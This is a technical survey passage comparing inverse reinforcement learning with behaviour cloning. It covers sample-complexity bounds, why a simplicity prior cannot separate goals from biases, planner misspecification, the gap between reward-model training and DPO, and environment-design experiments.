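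BC achieves the same d/n rate when the demonstrator's log-probabilities are linear in d features, as Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024. So the comparison depends on whether the reward or the policy can be described with fewer numbers. Suppose the reward for the robot in the hundred-room building depends on three features: chargers, wet floors and stairs. A policy table with four directions per room has three free probabilities per room, or 300 in all. By standard theory, the expected divergence is about d/(2n) for large n, so after 1,000 demonstrations it would be about 0.0015 for the reward and 0.15 for the table. But if the robot follows a simple habit that no reward built from the three features produces, such as keeping to the right-hand wall, BC with a suitable feature will do better. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws the same conclusion, leaving aside how much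 computation each method needs.

A direct analysis of maximum likelihood gives nearly the same rate in the deterministic case. This analysis holds for any number of demonstrations and for nonlinear rewards, whereas the new result requires linear rewards and a minimum amount of data. The new result is stronger when no reward in the class fits exactly. In that case, its error depends on the average log-ratio between the demonstrator's probabilities and the best model's, while the maximum likelihood guarantee also depends on the largest ratio, which can be infinite.

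The rate for the reward weights is of limited help for transfer, because the proof measures an error in the weights by how much it changes behaviour in the original environment. If one feature affects behaviour a thousand times less than another by this measure, the same guarantee allows an error in its weight about 32 times as large. If the robot's dislike of wet floors barely affected its route, the learner could still estimate that dislike badly long after it had learned to reproduce the route almost perfectly.

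IRL can also gain without predicting the demonstrator's actions. If the true reward is in the class, the learner can look for a policy whose average return is close to the demonstrator's under every reward in the class, as in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Its loss is then at most twice the largest error in estimating the demonstrator's return from the data, plus a term for the randomness bonus that the learner can set to zero. For linear rewards, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that for methods that ignore the dynamics and return smooth policies, including BC, errors can in the worst case grow exponentially with the length of the task. The IRL learner avoids this by planning, so the result supports combining a correct reward class with known dynamics, but doesn't support either alone.

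### A bound that seems to favour copying

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They considered a copied policy that picks the wrong action a fraction ε of the time in the states the demonstrator visits. Under any reward R, they proved, its average loss relative to the demonstrator is at most

2‖R‖∞ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ‖R‖∞ is the largest absolute reward. They compared this with a bound for SCIRL, an IRL method that also works by classification. SCIRL estimates the discounted feature totals that follow each action, finds weights that give the demonstrated actions the highest scores, and uses the same weights in a linear reward R̂. Its bound is

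C/(1 − γ) × [2‖R̂‖∞ ε/(1 − γ) + ε_Q].

Here ε_Q comes from errors in the estimated feature totals. The factor C is at least 1 and is large if the best policy for R̂ often visits states that the demonstrator rarely visits. If C = 1 and ε_Q = 0, the two bounds have the same form. Otherwise, SCIRL's bound is larger for the same ε and the same largest reward. Piot and colleagues concluded that estimating a reward "only adds errors".

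The algebra is right, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. If one method's loss is at most 100 and another's is at most 200, the actual losses could still be 50 and 5. The bounds are also very high. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the paper's experiments, the bound for copying is 20,000 ε‖R‖∞. No policy can lose more than 200‖R‖∞, so the bound is informative only if the copy errs less than 1% of the time.

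The two bounds also measure different things. The first limits the copied policy's loss under the true reward, whatever that is. The second limits how suboptimal the demonstrator is under the learned reward, and doesn't involve the true reward. A learned reward of zero everywhere would satisfy the second bound, with zero on both sides, even though it would be useless.

Finally, both bounds take the error rate ε as given, although the reason to restrict the reward class is to lower that rate when demonstrations are scarce. A lookup table has no entry for a room missing from the demonstrations, so its action there is a guess, while a classifier built on a few features may still predict the right action. ε is also the error of a different classifier in each bound, and the proofs don't require the two errors to be equal. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds don't capture everything,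 and their experiments in small random environments often favoured IRL.

### A small reward class without cloning

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does analyze how many demonstrations a learner needs. It studies single decisions, in which the learner sees a question, gives an answer, and earns a reward between 0 and 1. The training data pair each question with one good answer, though there may be millions. The learner knows that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates and assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among good answers. It only has to match the demonstrator's average reward, not the demonstrator's choices.

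Fitting the demonstrations by maximum likelihood can fail even with two candidate rewards. Suppose every question has the possible answers 0 and 1. Under the first candidate only 0 is correct, and under the second both are. The first is the true reward, so the demonstrator always answers 0, which fits both candidates. A learner that considers every policy consistent with either candidate can then match all the demonstrated answers and still answer 1 to every new question. This happens only if the learner makes an unlucky choice among policies that fit the demonstrations equally well, and most practical learners would avoid it by generalizing from the zeros.

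Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail without bad luck. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts 11 of them, and a false reward accepts the other 9 plus one of the 11. The demonstrator always gives this shared answer, but the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks uniformly among the correct answers. The shared answer then has probability 1/11 under the true reward and 1/10 under the false one, so maximum likelihood chooses the false reward, and more data only widen the gap in likelihood. The learner then picks uniformly among the ten answers that the false reward accepts, and is right 10% of the time.

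Plain BC would handle this example correctly by repeating the one answer it saw. The method that fails is closer to maximum-entropy IRL, which also assumes that a demonstrator chooses at random among equally good options. A small reward class is therefore not enough if the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator and commits to the single most likely reward.

Joshi and colleagues' learner hedges instead. It gives every candidate reward a weight of 1 and answers each question with the answer that candidates with the most total weight accept. When it sees the demonstrator's answer, it updates the weights as follows:

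- A candidate that rejects the demonstrator's answer drops to zero.
- A candidate that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's doubles.
- All other candidates keep their weight.

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the candidates that accept only the learner's answer, which drop to zero, weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrator's, which double. Meanwhile the true reward never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner is wrong. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total, the number of candidates |R|. Hence

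M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong. Doubling is essential because a plain majority vote among the remaining candidates can make nearly 500,000 mistakes in the worst case. In both examples above, the hedging learner gives the answer that every candidate accepts and is right from the start.

If the questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the demonstrator is always correct, then after m demonstrations the loss on a new question is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

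(16 log |R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. For a million candidate rewards, it requires several thousand demonstrations to keep the loss to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. An imperfect demonstrator adds a term that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m. Syed and Schapire's 2007 work already implied this slower rate for every demonstrator.

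Cloning has no such guarantee, because a small reward class can allow an unlimited variety of good demonstrators. If every answer to every question is correct, for example, the learner needs no data to earn full reward, but no amount of data would let it predict which answer a particular demonstrator will give to a new question. (A failed clone would also earn full reward here, so the example shows that cloning is unnecessary but not that it is harmful.) By contrast, a small policy class never requires a larger reward class when the demonstrator is optimal, because it needs only one reward per policy, which accepts exactly the answers that policy might give.

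The guarantee has two drawbacks for anyone who wants a reward to reuse. First, a direct implementation would have to track a weight for every candidate reward, and a network with a billion 32-bit parameters represents up to 2^(32 billion) of them. Second, the method never identifies a single reward. In the two-answer example, it always answers 0 and never learns whether 1 is acceptable, so it would have no basis for a decision if 0 became unavailable. Joshi and colleagues distinguish their approach from IRL for this reason. They argue that recovering the reward function from demonstrations alone is harder than earning as much reward as the demonstrator, and can be impossible even when the latter is easy.

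### When judging is easier than producing

The same comparison can be made at large scale in language-model training, although the rewards there come from people's preferences between pairs of answers rather than from demonstrations. Developers can train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

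The two-stage method usually works better than DPO, which is puzzling because its reward model learns from the same comparisons, and sampling new answers from the language model adds no new human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods should give the same result if both optimize perfectly and every reward in the class is the total log-probability of an answer under some policy. This is because the soft-optimal policy for such a reward is that same policy, which is also why BC is a form of IRL.

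They then trained models to summarize online posts, using the same starting model, preference data and optimizer for both methods. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method led by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for sampling barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier.

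Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the reward is simpler than the policy. In a maze, a reward only has to identify paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to rank the directions in every cell. If training finds simple rewards from less data, reinforcement learning only has to search the small subset of policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies. DPO also learns a reward made of log-probabilities, and as in AIRL, this reward already reflects everything that may happen later.

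This account doesn't restrict the reward class. The reward model and the language model have the same architecture and size, so the preference for simple rewards has to come from training. Swamy and colleagues report that much smaller reward models were about as good as full-size ones at picking the best of several summaries, which they offer as evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

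If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. Two experiments tested this prediction. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and the two-stage method improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the generated one. Computing this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Here the two-stage method brought no improvement, while further direct training still helped slightly.

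Both results match the prediction, but each change also had another effect that could explain the result. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. A reward model can't accurately predict the ROUGE-L score of a new post's summary without the reference summary, and training against an inaccurate reward would fail whatever explains the usual advantage. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

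*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports part of the argument with a proof that learning the reward first can need much less data than DPO when the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on few of the available features. This is because the corresponding policy is more complicated to learn than the reward. The proof relies on the true reward being sparse. The paper cites a finding that effective reward models can use just 4.2% to 7.5% of their parameters, but a sparse model could be good enough even if people's preferences aren't sparse.

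Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, they compared reward models that share the same language model, data and loss but compute the reward differently. Some use the log-probabilities of the answer, and others apply a linear function to the network's internal representation. Those that use log-probabilities often generalize worse, particularly when the wording of answers changes. The researchers argue that this isn't because such models have to produce answers as well as judge them. If so, part of the apparent benefit of a simple reward may come from how the network computes the reward.

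Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model on tasks without checkable solutions, using its own comparisons between answers. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This would be expected if models' advantage at judging answers over producing them grows with size. But larger models may also learn more from any training signal, and comparing the trained model with the original can't separate these two explanations.

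*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using a judge with 32 billion, and found that the gap in ability between them mattered. In Swamy and colleagues' work on summaries, by contrast, the reward model's size made little difference. A stronger judge may help in mathematics because it knows more of the subject. The same experiments also suggest caution about reusing rewards, because judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on similar answers but did not improve the 1.7-billion-parameter model when they scored its answers.

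*Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code, with a reward for reaching the verifiably correct verdict. Training on the model's own fresh attempts beat DPO on a fixed set by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. Since the correct verdicts were known, neither method had to learn a reward from preferences, so a simple learned reward can't explain the advantage of fresh attempts. Whatever does explain it could also account for part of the gap in summarization.

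## Whether simplicity can tell goals from mistakes

The methods described so far assume that a demonstrator acts optimally or soft-optimally, and search only for the reward. But people procrastinate, misjudge odds and give in to temptation in regular patterns that neither assumption covers. A learner could instead try to infer a person's decision-making habits together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to determine which combination of habits and reward is correct.

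They call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy a "planner". A planner may be rational, short-sighted or perverse. A planner p and a reward R fit a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner turns R into π. A planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives proves this. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, whereas assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator narrows the reward down to a family whose members differ by shaping.

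They combine this with a no-free-lunch theorem by Everitt and colleagues. If any reward function is possible, then for every policy there is some reward function under which the machine's loss is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, a machine choosing once between two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1, can lose at most 2. If it tosses a fair coin, it loses 1 on average when one action is worth 1 and the other −1. If it favours one action, it loses more than 1 on average when that action is worth −1 and the other 1.

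### Five explanations of one robot

The robot in the corridor has two actions, and its policy is "always right". At least five pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | Action predicted after the wire swap | What a machine maximizing this reward does in the original corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes long-run reward | 1 in cell 5 | left | Drives to the charger |
| Ignores the reward and goes right | 0 everywhere | right | Anything, since all actions tie |
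| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "right" | right | Drives to the charger |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "right" | right | Drives left, away from the charger |
| Minimizes long-run reward | −1 in cell 5 | left | Stays away from the charger |

Suppose the robot goes left to the charger after the swap. This rules out the three pairs that predict "right", but each has a close relative that fits both recordings. For example, the planner that ignores its reward could always take the action that leads toward cell 5. However many environments the learner sees, it can build a new version that stores the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the learner knows the whole policy, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a lack of data. (Amin and Singh's carefully chosen environments can resolve the ambiguity they study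 only because they assume an optimal demonstrator.)

The minimizing robot doesn't need a new version, because under any dynamics, minimizing a reward of −1 in cell 5 produces the same behaviour as maximizing a reward of 1 there.

### Why the simplest pair can be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Given any pair that fits, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes little extra code. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest such pair. A little more code turns the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most a constant more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The constant depends on the programming language,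 and the argument applies to languages in which it is small.

This proves only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the true pair, not that they are simpler. In the corridor they probably are simpler, since "always move right" is shorter than any planning routine. In a building with a hundred rooms, the shortest program for the policy may be a planning routine plus the charger's location, which is the true pair. In that case, a planner that ignores its reward would have to contain that program, so the true pair would be shorter by a few symbols.

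Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that people are more like the first case. A sensible account of a person's biases would have to state, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Such an account would be long, but the behaviour is complicated too, so the account could still be the shortest way to generate it. Their better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study they cite, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If reasonable observers divide the same behaviour into goals and mistakes differently, the shorter division isn't necessarily the right one.

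The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on this conjecture. Changing "maximize" to "minimize" in a program and reversing the signs of the rewards barely changes its length. So even if the true pair is simpler than every degenerate pair, it is only about as simple as its reverse. A learner that gives equal probability to R and −R assigns every policy an expected reward of zero, so it has no basis for choosing one.

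Other measures of simplicity don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs remain simple even if the measure also counts running time. Penalizing only the reward is worse. With an unrestricted planner, for example, an L1 penalty would always select the zero reward, however much data the learner had. Penalizing only the planner favours a planner that looks one step ahead and a reward that stores the policy.

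### What fixing the planner leaves for simplicity to do

This refutes only the proposal to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward with no other assumption. Applied IRL adds assumptions about the planner. Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum-entropy IRL both fix the planner before fitting a reward to the data, which excludes planners that minimize or ignore their reward.

Fixing the planner doesn't exclude the reward that gives 1 for each demonstrated action. That reward merely stores the policy, though, and requiring rewards to depend only on the state can rule it out. A simplicity prior over rewards can therefore be useful once another assumption has fixed the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it determines which behaviour counts as a mistake and can't be derived from observation alone.

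A stated assumption can describe people as biased rather than rational, and a bias that the learner knows about can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whatever two nearby prizes are worth, so the learner can't infer anything about the prizes from its path. An optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger prize, which lets the learner tell which prize is larger.

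Evidence other than actions can help too, but it also needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would show which reward she has, but reading this from her brain requires knowing what its parts represent. Asking her is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores its reward could produce the same words. Her answer is evidence about her goals only if people usually describe their goals truthfully. This is a modest assumption, but it is still an assumption about the planner.

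### Learning a planner from tasks with known rewards

A learner can also study how someone behaves when their goals are known, then use what it learns to infer their goals elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on 14×14 grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. They simulated 12 demonstrators: an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. They trained a neural network as the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others.

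They compared this with learning the planner and the rewards together, either from scratch or starting from a network trained to plan optimally. They scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when using it. They also moved the walls and checked how often the learned planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions.

| Source of the planner | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted with new walls, optimal demonstrator |
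|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be noisily optimal | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

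In a test with changed surroundings, the planner and reward learned from scratch predicted actions best, but the reward was nearly worthless. The no-free-lunch argument implies this kind of failure. Exact planning gave the best reward for the optimal demonstrator but the worst predictions. Many squares have several equally good actions, and a network may learn how a demonstrator chooses among them, which an exact planner can't do. The result for the reward learned from scratch calls for caution, because that reward earned exactly 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators and so may hardly have depended on which one the learner watched.

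Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their results support this only for the six demonstrators without noise, where exact planning always did better than the network trained on known rewards. Exact planning did worse than that network for five of the six noisy demonstrators, and for the noisily optimal one it earned 8.7% against the network's 91.4%.

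Using known rewards overcomes Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, but only by adding information from outside the behaviour. Someone has to say what the demonstrator wanted in the training tasks, and the demonstrator must have the same biases in the other tasks. The simulation guaranteed both. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

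### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong a learner's assumed planner can be when the learner has unlimited data. Boltzmann rationality, a common model, uses the same exponential formula as the soft-optimal model, but its action values ignore the demonstrator's future mistakes. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward with the right optimal policies from any demonstrator that takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward must also rank all other policies correctly, a learner that assumes either model can be wrong only about the noise level. A learner that assumes strict optimality tolerates no error in that assumption.

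A wrong noise level does little harm because it only rescales the reward. If the learner's policy includes a randomness bonus, the rescaling does some harm, but Villin and colleagues give an upper bound on it that grows with the square of the relative error in the noise level.

Errors in the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.9. The learner can add any shaping term 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the charger reward without affecting the fit. Let Φ be 200 in cell 5 and zero elsewhere. At a discount factor of 0.91, the added terms no longer cancel and leave a penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for each step that ends in cell 5. This penalty is more than the charger is worth, so a planner with the correct discount factor avoids the charger.

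Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, allows failures of this kind wherever actions matter. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences of scale and shaping, so 0 means the rewards rank policies identically and 1 is the maximum. With any such error, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the rewards. The same holds for any error in the assumed dynamics.

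These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and preferring simple rewards can rule some of them out. Both an L1 penalty and a state-only restriction would reject a shaping term of 200 added to a reward of 1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward class might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward stays in the class. In an extreme example from their 2022 paper, only one transition in the environment has a reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, and assuming the wrong discount factor does no harm.

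Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a negative result, in which a demonstrator very close to the assumed model leads to a large error in the reward. But they have to construct this demonstrator by altering the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data. They then assume that the log-probability of each action, under both the true and the assumed model, is strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ. Roughly, an action that loses appeal as a parameter rises must not regain it later. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

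(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities),

where c measures the strength of the concavity. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues tested this in grids where simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip, and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. For the game, they recorded ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model of the players more like this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

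In each of these tests, the learner knew everything about the reward except one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. This largely explains why the two groups disagree. Skalse and Abate allow every reward, while Hong and colleagues give the learner a tiny class of rewards that contains the true one, and assume that a unique reward fits best. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. The experiments are good evidence that a roughly correct planner is enough when the reward class is very small and contains the true reward.

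Some errors are harder to account for. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, so their preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that IRL generally can't identify the right optimal policy when demonstrators don't discount exponentially. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. No inferred reward captured the driver's behaviour, even when the noise and discount factor were also fitted. The researchers looked for such a scenario, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A poor fit is at least a sign that the learner's planner may be wrong.

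Missing data can also make an expert's actions look like mistakes. A doctor, for example, may have acted on a symptom that nobody recorded. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. This applies a preference for simplicity to gaps in the record instead of the reward, and the smallest change may not match what the doctor saw. Demonstrators may also improve with practice, but earlier methods for inferring people's suboptimality assume that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026).

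### What a successful transfer test supports

Suppose a robot can choose between a small charger worth 1 and a large one, and its trip ends at whichever it reaches first. It never errs, and it goes to the large charger only if that is at most one step farther away. One explanation is that the large charger is worth 3 and the robot is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. The large charger is then worth 1.5 times as much as the small one if it is one step farther, and 0.75 times as much if it is two. Another is that the large charger is worth 1.2 and the discount factor is 0.9, which makes those ratios 1.08 and 0.97. The two explanations predict the same choice for every pair of distances, so testing the robot on new layouts of this kind can't tell them apart.

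The two reward functions lead a machine that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 to act differently. It should travel up to ten extra steps to reach the large charger if that charger is worth 3, but only one if it is worth 1.2. The right choice depends on whether the robot's impatience was a mistake or part of its goal.

Accurate predictions in a new environment are therefore evidence for the reward and planner together, not for the simple reward alone. Researchers can check the reward separately in simulation, as Shah and colleagues did, but usually not with real people.

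Assuming the wrong planner can also distort a comparison between simple and complex rewards. A flexible reward can fit a demonstrator's mistakes as if they were preferences, and so predict better than a simple reward that is closer to the true one. A fairer test would compare the reward classes under one planner, then repeat the comparison under others to see whether the same class still performs best.

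## Experiments in small random environments

Researchers who write the true reward themselves can check an inferred reward directly against it. The cleanest checks use randomly generated environments with a few dozen states. Standard algorithms can find the exact best policy for any reward in environments this small, so a poor score is due to the inferred reward rather than a planner that failed to optimize it. A table can hold a separate entry for every state, so no method benefits from a lucky choice of features. Researchers can also generate hundreds of environments, so the average score doesn't depend on a single environment that happens to suit a method.

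### Dense, sparse and state-only true rewards

Piot and colleagues, whose error bounds seemed to favour copying, ran an experiment of this kind in 2013. They generated 100 problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action could lead to between two and five randomly chosen next states, and the discount factor was 0.99. For each problem they computed the best policy and recorded it for 50 to 500 steps.

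SCIRL, relative entropy IRL and a classifier that copied actions each learned from the recordings. Relative entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's feature totals while staying as close as possible to random behaviour, so it also received 500 steps of random behaviour. Piot and colleagues then computed the exact best policy for each inferred reward. They scored every policy by the share of the demonstrator's value that it lost, averaged over all starting states. They did this for 10,000 recordings of each length.

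The experiment used three kinds of true reward. The dense reward gave every state-action pair its own number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sparse reward was non-zero for at most 2% of pairs. The state-only reward gave each state its own normally distributed number, regardless of the action.

To test transfer, they made 50 altered versions of each problem, in which every action could lead to the same next states as before but with new probabilities. They also scored the demonstrator's original policy in these versions, since a copying method that made no errors would produce exactly that policy.

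| True reward | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Copying did better as recordings grew longer | Copying did better, and a perfect copy lost little |
| Sparse | IRL did better | With enough data, IRL beat even a perfect copy |
| State-only | IRL did better by more | IRL beat a perfect copy with less data |

Copying works well with the dense reward because the best action is usually the one with the highest immediate reward. The largest of ten rewards averages 1.54, so a policy that always takes it earns a discounted total of about 154, and a single random action loses about 1% of that. IRL has to estimate 250 to 1,000 separate numbers. With a state-only reward, all the actions in a state earn the same immediate reward and differ only in their consequences. Copying gives no way to infer those consequences in states missing from the demonstrations, and new dynamics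 change them in every state.

Piot and colleagues suggest that simple rewards may be easier to learn, and that copying does worse when immediate rewards are a poor guide to action. With both the sparse and state-only rewards, an action's immediate reward rarely separates good actions from bad ones, so planning ahead matters more. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the pattern, because IRL did better with the state-only reward, which was non-zero in practically every state, than with the sparse one.

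The experiment varied the simplicity of the true reward but didn't change the learners. Its results therefore help predict when inferring a reward is worthwhile, but they can't show whether a learner should prefer simple rewards.

The design also favoured IRL by giving its planner the exact new dynamics. The average over all starting states included many that the recording never reached, where the classifier's choices were only guesses. On the other hand, the changes in dynamics were mild. They did not include changes like swapping the corridor robot's wires, which would make each action lead to a cell that the action couldn't reach before.

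### Choosing where to watch

Observing the demonstrator in several environments can resolve ambiguities that more data from one environment cannot. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose these environments. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and picks the dynamics T that achieve

max_T min_π E_R[V*(R,T) − V^π(R,T)].

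Here V*(R,T) is the best possible value under reward R and dynamics T, V^π(R,T) is the value of policy π, and the average is over the rewards the learner still considers possible. For each environment, the learner finds the policy that loses the least value on average across those rewards. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest. If an environment has no reachable rewards, every policy does equally well and the expected loss is near zero, so the learner tends to avoid it.

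One test used a maze with three goal squares worth 1 and several lava squares worth −1. The learner could add or move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each of three mazes. It located all three goals and every strip of lava. When the maze stayed the same, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never learned about the other two. With randomly placed obstacles, the learner also failed to find all the goals, and some mazes had no route to any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues show only example runs for the random mazes, so this comparison is mainly illustrative.

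A more systematic test used a version of AIRL in which all environments share one state-only reward g, but each has its own shaping term h. The tasks were moving a point through a maze and controlling three simulated robots. Demonstrations came from 20 environments, and testing used ten others. The environments differed in their walls, gravity or robot's body. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. The table gives average scores in the test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. RIME is an imitation method that uses demonstrations from several environments to train a single policy for all of them.

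| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME, random environments | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| BC, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Variety improved AIRL's scores for the hopper and the half-cheetah, but choosing the environments brought no further gain there. It did help in the maze and for the swimmer. For the swimmer, however, simple copying beat every IRL method and even the expert's score, because the copied policies barely suffered from the changes in gravity and body. (BC's results for the hopper are identical to GAIL's for the half-cheetah, including the standard errors, so one of them may be a copying error.)

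In the maze, extra demonstrations in a single environment helped AIRL little and did not make up for the lack of varied environments. The learner that chose its environments reached about 65% of the expert's level after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off.

### A guarantee, and the bias it leaves

Villin and colleagues developed a selection rule that needs less computation and has a guarantee. For each environment, they calculate how strongly a small change in the reward weights would alter the soft-optimal policy. The rule then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the combinations of weights on which the learner has little data. In theory, the learner must first cycle through all the environments to get an estimate good enough to guide its choices.

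Suppose the learner has made n choices and seen m demonstrations after each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its loss in a new environment P is then at most

d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g⊥(P) B².

In the first term, d_U is the number of independent weight combinations that at least one training environment reveals, and d⋆ is a similar number that allows for noise in the demonstrations. The term shrinks with more demonstrations and doesn't grow with the number of available environments.

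The second term is a bias that more demonstrations can't reduce. It equals B² · g⊥(P), where B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector and g⊥(P) measures how much the best policy in P depends on weight combinations that no training environment reveals. The bias disappears if the training environments together reveal every weight combination that matters in P.

To test the method, Villin and colleagues generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose among ten sets of dynamics and saw 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each from a soft-optimal demonstrator. In "uniformly diverse" training sets, they tried to make all pairs of environments equally different. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments resembled each other and others were unlike the rest. They tested each method on 1,000 unseen dynamics and recorded the worst loss. The table gives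 this loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking turns at first, then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, environments with the largest expected loss | 3.32 | 16.52 |
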